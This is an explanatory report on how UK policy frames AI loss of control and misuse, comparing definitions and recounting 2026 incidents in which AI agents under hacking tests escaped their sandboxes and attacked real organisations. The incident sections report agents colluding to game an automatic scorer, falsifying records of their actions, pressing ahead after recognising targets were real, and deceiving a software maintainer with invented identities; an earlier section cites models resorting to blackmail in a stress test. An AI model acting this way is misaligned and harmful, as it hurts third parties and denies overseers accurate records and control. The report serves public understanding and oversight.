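# Loss of Control and Misuse by Bad Actors: The Two Extreme AI Risks in UK Policy Debate

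## How British policy came to name two extreme AI risks

When British ministers, MPs and security officials discuss the worst that artificial intelligence (AI) could do, they mostly mean two dangers, which officials call loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means that nobody could reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. Misuse means that malicious people could use AI systems that work as intended to attack computer networks or make weapons. The pairing dates from the autumn of 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government was preparing an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and it remained in use after that government left office.

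### Frontier models, agents and open weights

Most of the debate concerns frontier AI. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) defined this for the summit as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The models covered by the definition therefore change over time. In 2023 they included the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which newer models have long since overtaken. The definition left out powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

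Developers build a frontier model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's billions of numerical parameters until it is good at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on selected material so that it behaves more as they and its users want. Developers do not program the resulting behaviour line by line, and in 2023 they could explain very little of it by inspecting the parameters. Much of the worry about both risks comes from this, because developers who cannot fully predict a model's behaviour cannot guarantee what it will do for a malicious user or when it acts without supervision.

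An AI agent is a model joined to software that prompts it to make a plan, gives it tools such as a web browser, and runs the plan step by step with little human direction. In 2023, agents often got stuck in loops. Three years later, in a statement to Parliament titled *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI described agents that worked for hours or days after a person had set the task (Narayan, 2026). He also cited government tests showing that the length of cyber security tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models had substantially beaten that trend.

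The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can copy the model, run it privately and alter it. The developer then can't monitor how people use the model, block some of them or withdraw it, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. The UK government's paper warned that fine-tuning was already cheap enough in 2023 for other people to remove a model's safety features. Openness also helps researchers, including those who study safety, so the paper did not treat open release as simply a mistake. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, singles out open release and calls for stronger safeguards on releases that nobody can reverse.

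### What makes a risk extreme

An extreme risk is a risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm to a whole country or to humanity, even if its probability is low or unknown. British emergency planners are used to low probabilities but find unknown ones much harder to handle, because their method requires a numerical estimate.

The government keeps an internal National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version, most recently the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which assesses its likelihood and its impact, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains. The scales, set out in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), run from 1 to 5:

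| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant |
| 5 | above 25% | catastrophic |

Impact and likelihood are separate scores. A future pandemic gets 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, while a national power outage is also catastrophic but much less likely. The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because attackers' intentions and methods change faster.

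Assessors score a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. For a pandemic, that is an illness that causes symptoms in up to half the population. Scoring this scenario stops one department from submitting its best case while another submits its worst. In official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), risk owners were told to base each scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent.

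Loss of control is hard to assess with this procedure. No society has lost control of its AI systems, so there is no historical frequency to work from. In 2023 many experts thought the likelihood very low, while others thought AI development was heading towards loss of control by default, so the same risk could fall in the bottom band or the top one depending on whose view was used. The instruction to exclude highly unlikely extremes does not resolve this, because experts disagree about whether loss of control is itself highly unlikely, and a sceptic would exclude the whole risk.

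The scales have other problems. The impact scale stops at 5, so a severe pandemic and a permanent loss of human control over the future would get the same score. A danger that might arrive in ten years barely counts in a five-year assessment, even if preparing for it would take all ten. If assessors followed the rule on malicious acts, they would assess misuse over two years and accidental loss of control over five, which would make the two hard to compare.

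Some kinds of misuse are easier to assess than loss of control. Criminals and hostile states attack British computer systems all the time, so assessors can start from a record and ask how much AI changes it. There is no such record for an AI-assisted biological attack that kills millions, and in that respect it resembles loss of control more than ordinary cyber crime. The register has so far listed AI itself under chronic risks, the slow pressures that assessors handle by a separate method. The two dangers fit the register's method poorly, which helps explain why ministers have had to argue about them in speeches, declarations and letters, without the kind of agreed score that they have for floods. The poor fit does not indicate how large either risk is.

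### From three headings to two

The British government published two papers in October 2023 to prepare for the Bletchley summit. In the discussion paper on frontier AI, officials sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms included unreliable information, lost jobs and biased decisions. Misuse covered biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and deliberate disinformation. Loss of control could happen in two ways, which might reinforce each other. People might increasingly hand important decisions to AI systems until they could not easily take them back, or the systems might act to gain influence and reduce human control.

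The paper was guarded throughout. It described the help that models then gave to cyber attackers as limited, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It ranked the danger that the public would lose trust in AI, and so forgo its benefits, above all the others. Its findings about what models can do are now out of date, but its headings are still used. The companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, came from the Government Office for Science, which had consulted experts between April and September 2023 and drew up scenarios for AI up to 2030. Both papers state that they are not government policy, so the vocabulary entered Whitehall in documents to which no minister was committed.

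The AI Safety Summit gave the two risks more standing. On 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Its central passage on frontier AI traces substantial risks to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users want. The signatories were most concerned about cyber security and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

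The declaration mentions fairness, bias and privacy in an earlier paragraph on societal harms. But where it turns to the dangers particular to the most capable models, it keeps only two of the three headings, separated by whether anyone intends the harm. Governments with very different politics could probably accept this simple division. However, the discussion paper had given real space to people gradually and willingly handing over decisions, and the declaration hints at this at most, in a phrase about unintended problems of alignment.

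The declaration created no legal duties. Its signatories promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies in response, which could differ between countries.

### An institute, a new name and a speech by the head of MI5

Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute during the summit. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), it was the first state-backed organisation in the world to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. Its main job is to test new models before and after their release. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", a phrase quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing.

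AISI's programme still covers loss of control, although the new name could suggest a turn towards misuse, since security work is usually directed against an adversary. One of its teams designs ways to keep a possibly untrustworthy AI system in check, for instance by having a second system flag suspicious behaviour for a person to examine. Another funds research on making systems do what people intend. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, Narayan (2025) listed tracking abilities that could help AI to evade human control among the institute's priorities. AISI's report of that month, which a peer later read out in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, described the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

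On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, director general of the domestic security service MI5, used his annual speech on threats to raise the possible future dangers of autonomous AI systems able to "evade human oversight and control". In remarks reported by LBC (2025), he said MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating human adversaries and now had to examine this risk too. He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as broadly a tech optimist. He allowed that AI might never "mean" anyone harm, but thought it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

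McCallum disclosed no incident or intelligence, so the speech is weak evidence that loss of control is likely. It mattered because the head of an agency built to counter people with hostile intentions had told the public that his staff were thinking about a danger that might involve no such person. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted the warning in the question he submitted for a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026. In that debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*, he went much further than McCallum, speaking of human extinction and his fear that Britain might have only about five years to act.

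According to the House of Lords Library's briefing for the same debate, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, though some systems had begun to show rudimentary forms of the abilities needed to do so. That assessment soon became outdated. In September 2026 Narayan reported to the Commons that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended over the summer, in incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

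### Who takes part

Andy Burnham, the Labour Prime Minister, now leads on the subject himself and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Narayan answers for the subject in Parliament. Ministers get most of their technical advice from AISI, whose directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) observed that the institute is in a delicate position because it keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while calls for regulation grow louder. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, sees misuse at first hand because organisations under attack report to it.

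Select committees of backbench MPs question ministers and publish recommendations. The business committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, has been the most active on AI in late 2026. More than 100 parliamentarians support ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, argues for a wider law that would require testing before release and let regulators step in when a model poses serious risks to individuals or society. AI companies also take part in the debate, and Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the last weekend of November.

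At the start of December 2026, the two risks are more closely linked in British politics than at any time since Bletchley. On 30 November, Byrne asked Burnham about both in a single question, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham read out AISI's heavily qualified warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He also told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though he gave no totals, and some of the rise may come from victims recognising AI more often. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026); the investigation continues. Britain still has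 no law written specifically for the developers of frontier models. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham proposes international agreement on four guardrails during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The government also plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

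## What loss of control over an AI system means

Most published definitions of loss of control describe people being unable to reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, but they differ on how serious the failure must be. Some cover any failure to direct a system, however brief, while others apply only when people could not regain control without enormous cost. The same incident can therefore count as a loss of control under European guidance and as an ordinary malfunction under the scientific review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit.

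### The parts of control

Controlling an AI system means being able to know what it is doing, correct it when it goes wrong, stop it if correction fails, and undo the damage. People can lose some of these abilities while keeping others. Ministers have described similar abilities but have not offered them as a definition of control. The first guardrail that the Prime Minister's Office proposed in November 2026 was that AI should do what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". In September, Narayan had promised investment in the capacity to understand AI, to control it and "to recover when something goes wrong".

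To control an AI system, operators must first know what it is doing, because they cannot correct a fault they have not noticed. An operator may see every command an agent runs and still not know what the agent is working towards. A log of several days' work may also be too long for anyone to read in time to intervene.

Correction means changing how a system behaves while it keeps working, for example by giving it a new instruction, narrowing its permissions or retraining it. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but stopping a system is much harder if copies are running elsewhere or if a hospital could not function without it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat. If engineers restore a network while a dormant copy survives on some device, they may face the same threat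 again.

Undoing what an AI system has done is a separate ability from stopping it. Switching off a program does not restore deleted records or return money that has left an account. Few published definitions of loss of control cover whether actions can be undone, so a short incident with permanent effects can fall outside them even if it does more harm than a long one.

### The active form and misalignment

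The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which the House of Lords Library summarised for peers, divided loss of control into active and passive forms, much like the two routes in the British discussion paper of 2023. In the active form, the AI system undermines human control, perhaps by concealing what it does or resisting shutdown, and in the passive form, people stop meaningfully overseeing it.

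Someone could deliberately build a system to escape control, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Saying that a system has aims need not imply that it is conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the relevant abilities, including deception, purely by a system's outputs and their effects.

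Their report describes two ways in which misalignment arises. In goal misspecification, developers train the system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at answering correctly. The researchers wanted accuracy but had rewarded approval, which is easier to measure.

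In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour throughout training, so nobody could tell from the agent's good results which goal it had learned. The agent could still move through the game competently. This kind of fault is worrying in a more powerful system because a competent system with the wrong goal is usually harder to spot than an incompetent one.

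Much misaligned behaviour does not involve a loss of control. An early version of one leading chatbot sometimes threatened its users, which nobody had intended, but it could not have carried out the threats. The 2026 report gives three conditions for loss of control. The system must have abilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it with enough access and permissions to do so. For example, an agent that can rent computing power has more opportunity to undermine control than a customer service chatbot does.

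Models with harmless goals can also behave this way. The House of Lords Library cites a study in which researchers gave models ordinary business goals inside a fictional company and put them under pressure. Some of the models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. This was a stress test in an artificial setting, so it is evidence that such behaviour can occur, but little evidence of how often it would occur in normal use.

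*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that an aligned system, one that robustly pursues its developers' objectives, will remain controllable by them. But control does not require alignment, since developers may be able to control a misaligned system with sufficient safety measures, such as close monitoring and tight permissions. Control is therefore the fallback when alignment fails. Britain's AI Security Institute evidently thinks this fallback is needed. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its directors telling the Prime Minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

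Directing a system also requires more than literal obedience. Uuk and colleagues take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy a distinction between four kinds of control:

- **Explicit:** the system follows orders to the letter.
- **Implicit:** it applies common sense to them.
- **Intention-based:** it works out what the person probably wants.
- **Delegated:** it acts without waiting for an order, on its estimate of what people would approve of.

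Literal obedience can be dangerous when an order is badly worded, so developers give AI systems more room to interpret orders. The more room a system has, the harder it is to predict. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, which happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Read strictly, this definition is very easy to meet, because developers already cannot fully predict what their models will do. It also considers only the developer's control, so a company could have full control, in this sense, of a system that its users and the government could not control at all.

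### How people lose control passively

Passive loss of control can happen without a misaligned system. People would have lost control if they could no longer judge a system's outputs or act on their own judgement, even if every output were what the designers wanted. The House of Lords Library names several causes, which tend to reinforce one another.

Opacity can weaken human control over an AI system. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warned that it is often unclear why a system has produced a result, and that people often don't know AI is being used in a way that affects them. An official who receives a recommendation without intelligible reasons can accept it or redo the work, and redoing it defeats the purpose of the system. Speed makes this worse. If a system decides thousands of cases an hour, a human team can check only a sample, and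 the committee noted that errors may then cause harm on a huge scale very quickly.

Over-trust, or automation bias, is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from deciding an asylum claim, but correcting a machine also takes extra effort in most offices.

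Reliance on AI can also weaken the skills people would need to take over again. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. If this happened across an organisation, switching the system off would become harder every year, and the decision to use it, though easy to reverse at first, might eventually become almost irreversible. The evidence so far concerns individuals over short periods, and the 2026 report calls the idea that such effects could add up across a whole society highly speculative.

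Once organisations start handing decisions to AI systems, competition discourages them from stopping. A firm that has a person check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, and the same applies to armies and perhaps to governments. Each may be making a sensible choice given what the others are doing.

Researchers have paid less attention to the passive form. The 2026 report covers it mainly in a footnote and a chapter on human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues exclude it from their review of 19 studies, in which they rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and it covers only the active form in models available up to mid-2025.

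### Four definitions and a parliamentary answer

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It was unclear whether this covered cases in which people could regain control, but only with great difficulty. The 2026 edition settles the point by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This is still a high bar, and the report expressly distinguishes loss of control from the unintended behaviour of existing systems. Because the system must be outside anyone's control, the definition excludes a stolen model that the thief successfully directs, even though its owner has lost control of it.

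Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 wording to plan responses. If recovery would be extremely costly, governments need emergency plans, and if it would be impossible, they can only prepare beforehand. Among recoverable cases, he distinguishes adversarial ones, in which a system resists containment, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. An automatic circuit-breaker that cuts the connection between the systems may end an accidental case, but an adversarial system may adapt to each measure, so the authorities would have to escalate.

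The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, and the definition does not require lasting effects or serious harm.

RAND Europe, a research institute, put more weight on consequences in a report that the British government commissioned. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition suits emergency planners, who care about damage, but it requires someone to judge during an incident whether the results could become catastrophic.

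In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) replace the single threshold with degrees. They looked through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They then ranked these by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting it, in their comparison, is like catching a row of dominoes partway through its fall. Standing the fallen pieces up again is not part of the measure. They arrived at three degrees:

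- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in the extinction of humanity.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at an economic cost of about $1.4 billion. They started from the $1 billion threshold that American officials used in 2011 to decide when a cyber attack on data counted as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. They draw the line between Bounded and Strict loss of control at permanent, absolute catastrophe, and say that neither boundary is exact.

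The scheme gives officials a word, Deviation, for small failures, which the other definitions either ignore or group with large ones. Its measurements are weaker than its graph suggests, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. In practice, the scheme ranks events only by cost. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion, far above the threshold, so none of them is an example of Deviation. They also left out the gradual disempowerment of people because it was too uncertain, which excluded much of the passive form of loss of control.

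The British government has not published its own definition. In February 2026 an MP asked the science department how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan replied on 5 March but answered neither question. He wrote that models might behave in unintended or unforeseen ways, that many experts took seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control, and that AISI was researching the relevant abilities and tendencies. He mentioned up to £27 million for alignment research and repeated that the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. The opening of the reply closely follows his December 2025 answer to a different question.

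The reply implies that loss of control results from unintended behaviour by models. That fits the active form but leaves out cases where officials stop checking. Eight days earlier, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, had told Parliament that the science department's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. Officials could hardly have written those scenarios without some idea of what loss of control means, so a working definition probably exists inside government.

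### Testing the definitions on four cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. The table shows how each definition would probably apply to four invented examples.

| Example | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU code of practice | Somani and colleagues (RAND Europe) | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm switches off a faulty trading program within minutes | No | No | No | Deviation |
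| Officials approve every recommendation of a system they cannot check | Only if going back would be extremely costly | Arguable | Only if the results could be catastrophic | No clear place |
| An agent exceeds its permissions and its operators stop it | No | Arguably yes | Only if the results could be catastrophic | Deviation |
| A system runs where no one can shut it down | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the results could be catastrophic | Bounded or Strict, depending on the damage |

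The trading program falls outside three of the definitions partly because they concern general-purpose AI, and a trading program does one job. If the firm had used a general-purpose model, its staff's failure to direct it for a few minutes might meet the European definition, but not the 2026 report's, since the off switch worked. The example also raises a difficulty for Stix and colleagues, because a $2 billion loss before anyone reached the switch would put the program above Deviation even though it was easy to stop.

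The officials' system has not malfunctioned and can still be switched off, but they can no longer tell whether it is right, so they have no real ability to correct it. Under the 2026 report, whether this counts as loss of control depends on whether the office still employs people who could do the work themselves. The same office might therefore have control one year and lose it a few years later without any change to the software. The RAND Europe definition covers only autonomous systems. If officials approve everything a system recommends, the system is making the decisions, even though it may not sound autonomous.

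Definitions of loss of control differ most over an agent that exceeds its permissions. Stix and colleagues argue that the European wording already covers real cases, such as a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal appears to go further, since it covers any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". But under the 2026 report, an agent that people can readily stop has not caused a loss of control. Narayan described mostly similar incidents to MPs in September 2026 and did not call them loss of control.

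The definitions are most alike for a system that no one can shut down, but even then they differ if the system does no harm. A program that only copied itself from server to server would meet the 2026 report's definition if removing it was impossible or extremely costly. The RAND Europe definition would exclude it unless the consequences could become catastrophic. Stix and colleagues would struggle to classify it, because it is highly persistent but not severe, and they measure persistence and severity by the same sum of money.

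Narayan's March reply does not settle any of the four cases.

### Detecting and reporting incidents

These disagreements affect how people decide which events to record, report and treat as emergencies. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to look for, and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and criteria for detection. Without a shared definition, one developer might log an agent's breach of its permissions as a software fault while another logged the same thing as a loss of control, and an official comparing their records could not tell whether such breaches were becoming more common.

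The threshold for reporting loss of control can be too high or too low. If developers had to report only irrecoverable events, the first report would arrive too late to help anyone, and recoverable failures that might have given a warning would go unrecorded. If they had to report every instance of a model cheating on a test, officials would receive so many reports that they might stop reading them. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" in this way could make people dismiss the larger danger as speculative. Older uses of the phrase "loss of control", which need not involve a catastrophe, add to the confusion. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, and in cyber security it can mean unauthorised access to personal data.

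Reporting and emergency powers probably need different thresholds. Reporting needs a low threshold, close to the European wording, so that regulators can see patterns among small failures. The threshold for emergency powers needs to be high because measures such as shutting down networks or power supplies would themselves do great harm. Gruetzemacher chose the narrow definition with such measures in mind. The main advantage of defining loss of control by degrees is that both thresholds could be set on the same scale.

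In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the summer's, in a House of Commons letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Under the Prime Minister's second guardrail, developers would be "quick to report incidents", but someone would have to specify which incidents. California's law already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control.

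Passive loss of control may never produce an incident, so incident reports would do little to reveal it. An organisation could instead track how often its staff reject a system's recommendations, and treat a rate near zero as a warning. The 2026 report mentions another method, the reliance drill, in which an organisation tests whether its employees depend too heavily on AI. A department could run one by inserting known errors into a system's recommendations and counting how many its officials catch.

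## AI agents that went beyond their instructions in 2026

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during tests. In September, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, and researchers soon found signs of failed attempts on American and Canadian ones. Until that summer, British politicians who worried about loss of control had mostly laboratory experiments to cite.

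The incidents disclosed that summer all began with tests of hacking ability, which developers run before release to learn what safeguards a model needs. In a typical exercise, an agent has to break into a computer on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that would block this kind of work, to find out the most the model can do. With the filters off, the isolation of the test environment, or sandbox, matters much more than in ordinary use.

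### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some of them gained access from 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then found login details that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. The agents used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the company's machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

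The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many of them worked together to find ways to make the automatic scorer pass them, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

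OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part in the attack. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' written reasoning (the text a model produces as it works) showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the task.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and small falsifications succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Rough accurately told MPs that the agents "took steps to conceal their activity", but wherever the investigators found a motive, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The difference matters for judging intent, although a false record could mislead a human investigator just as easily.

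Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off access on 13 July, by which time the agents had taken about 17,600 recorded actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It announced the breach on 16 July, knowing that an autonomous system was responsible, but did not name OpenAI, according to The New York Times' *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

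OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. In May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were misbehaving in the same way, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, the agents reached the internet again by another route.

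These human errors don't explain why the agents behaved as they did, but OpenAI found evidence that its training may have unintentionally reinforced the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. This resembles goal misspecification, since the training seems to have rewarded success on tasks without ruling out illegitimate methods. OpenAI has promised tighter network controls, closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, changes to training and a more centralised incident response.

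### The three incidents Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. Each time, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the internet accessible.

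In one exercise, Irregular gave its fictional target company a name that matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked it. Over four runs, it took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

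Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry, intending a fictional company to install it. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to continue the attack. Early in its reasoning, the model had written that this would be an attack and "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

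Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and started contacting the three organisations four days later. None of the victims it reached had noticed the intrusions. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case involving the same supplier, Irregular. One of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target in one of Irregular's tests.

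Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). There are good reasons for this view. The company had told its models to attack and had given them false information about where they were, and the models used basic methods. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it reaches a real system, because most of the runs probably never reached one.

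### AISI's incident

AISI's tests produced the most deceptive conduct of the summer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, across seven models, of a hacking exercise in which agents had to work through a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in about a fifth of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

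That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping they would run them, and left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of one of the files opened it only in a secure environment.

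AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no resulting harm, worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the other people affected. It has since tightened controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

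AISI's investigation distinguished several causes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or how they were allowed to use the internet, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

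AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and its evidence is mixed. If the agent thought they were characters in an exercise, its deception is less alarming as a sign of how it would treat real people, but the maintainer would have faced the same attack either way. AISI also investigated itself, though it has said it intends METR to carry out an independent review.

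### What the government said had gone wrong

On 7 September Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs that all the incidents had arisen in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. He added that some environments were misconfigured, some tasks were impossible, and some models had kept treating the real internet as a simulation. He said that existing good practice as advised by the NCSC, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

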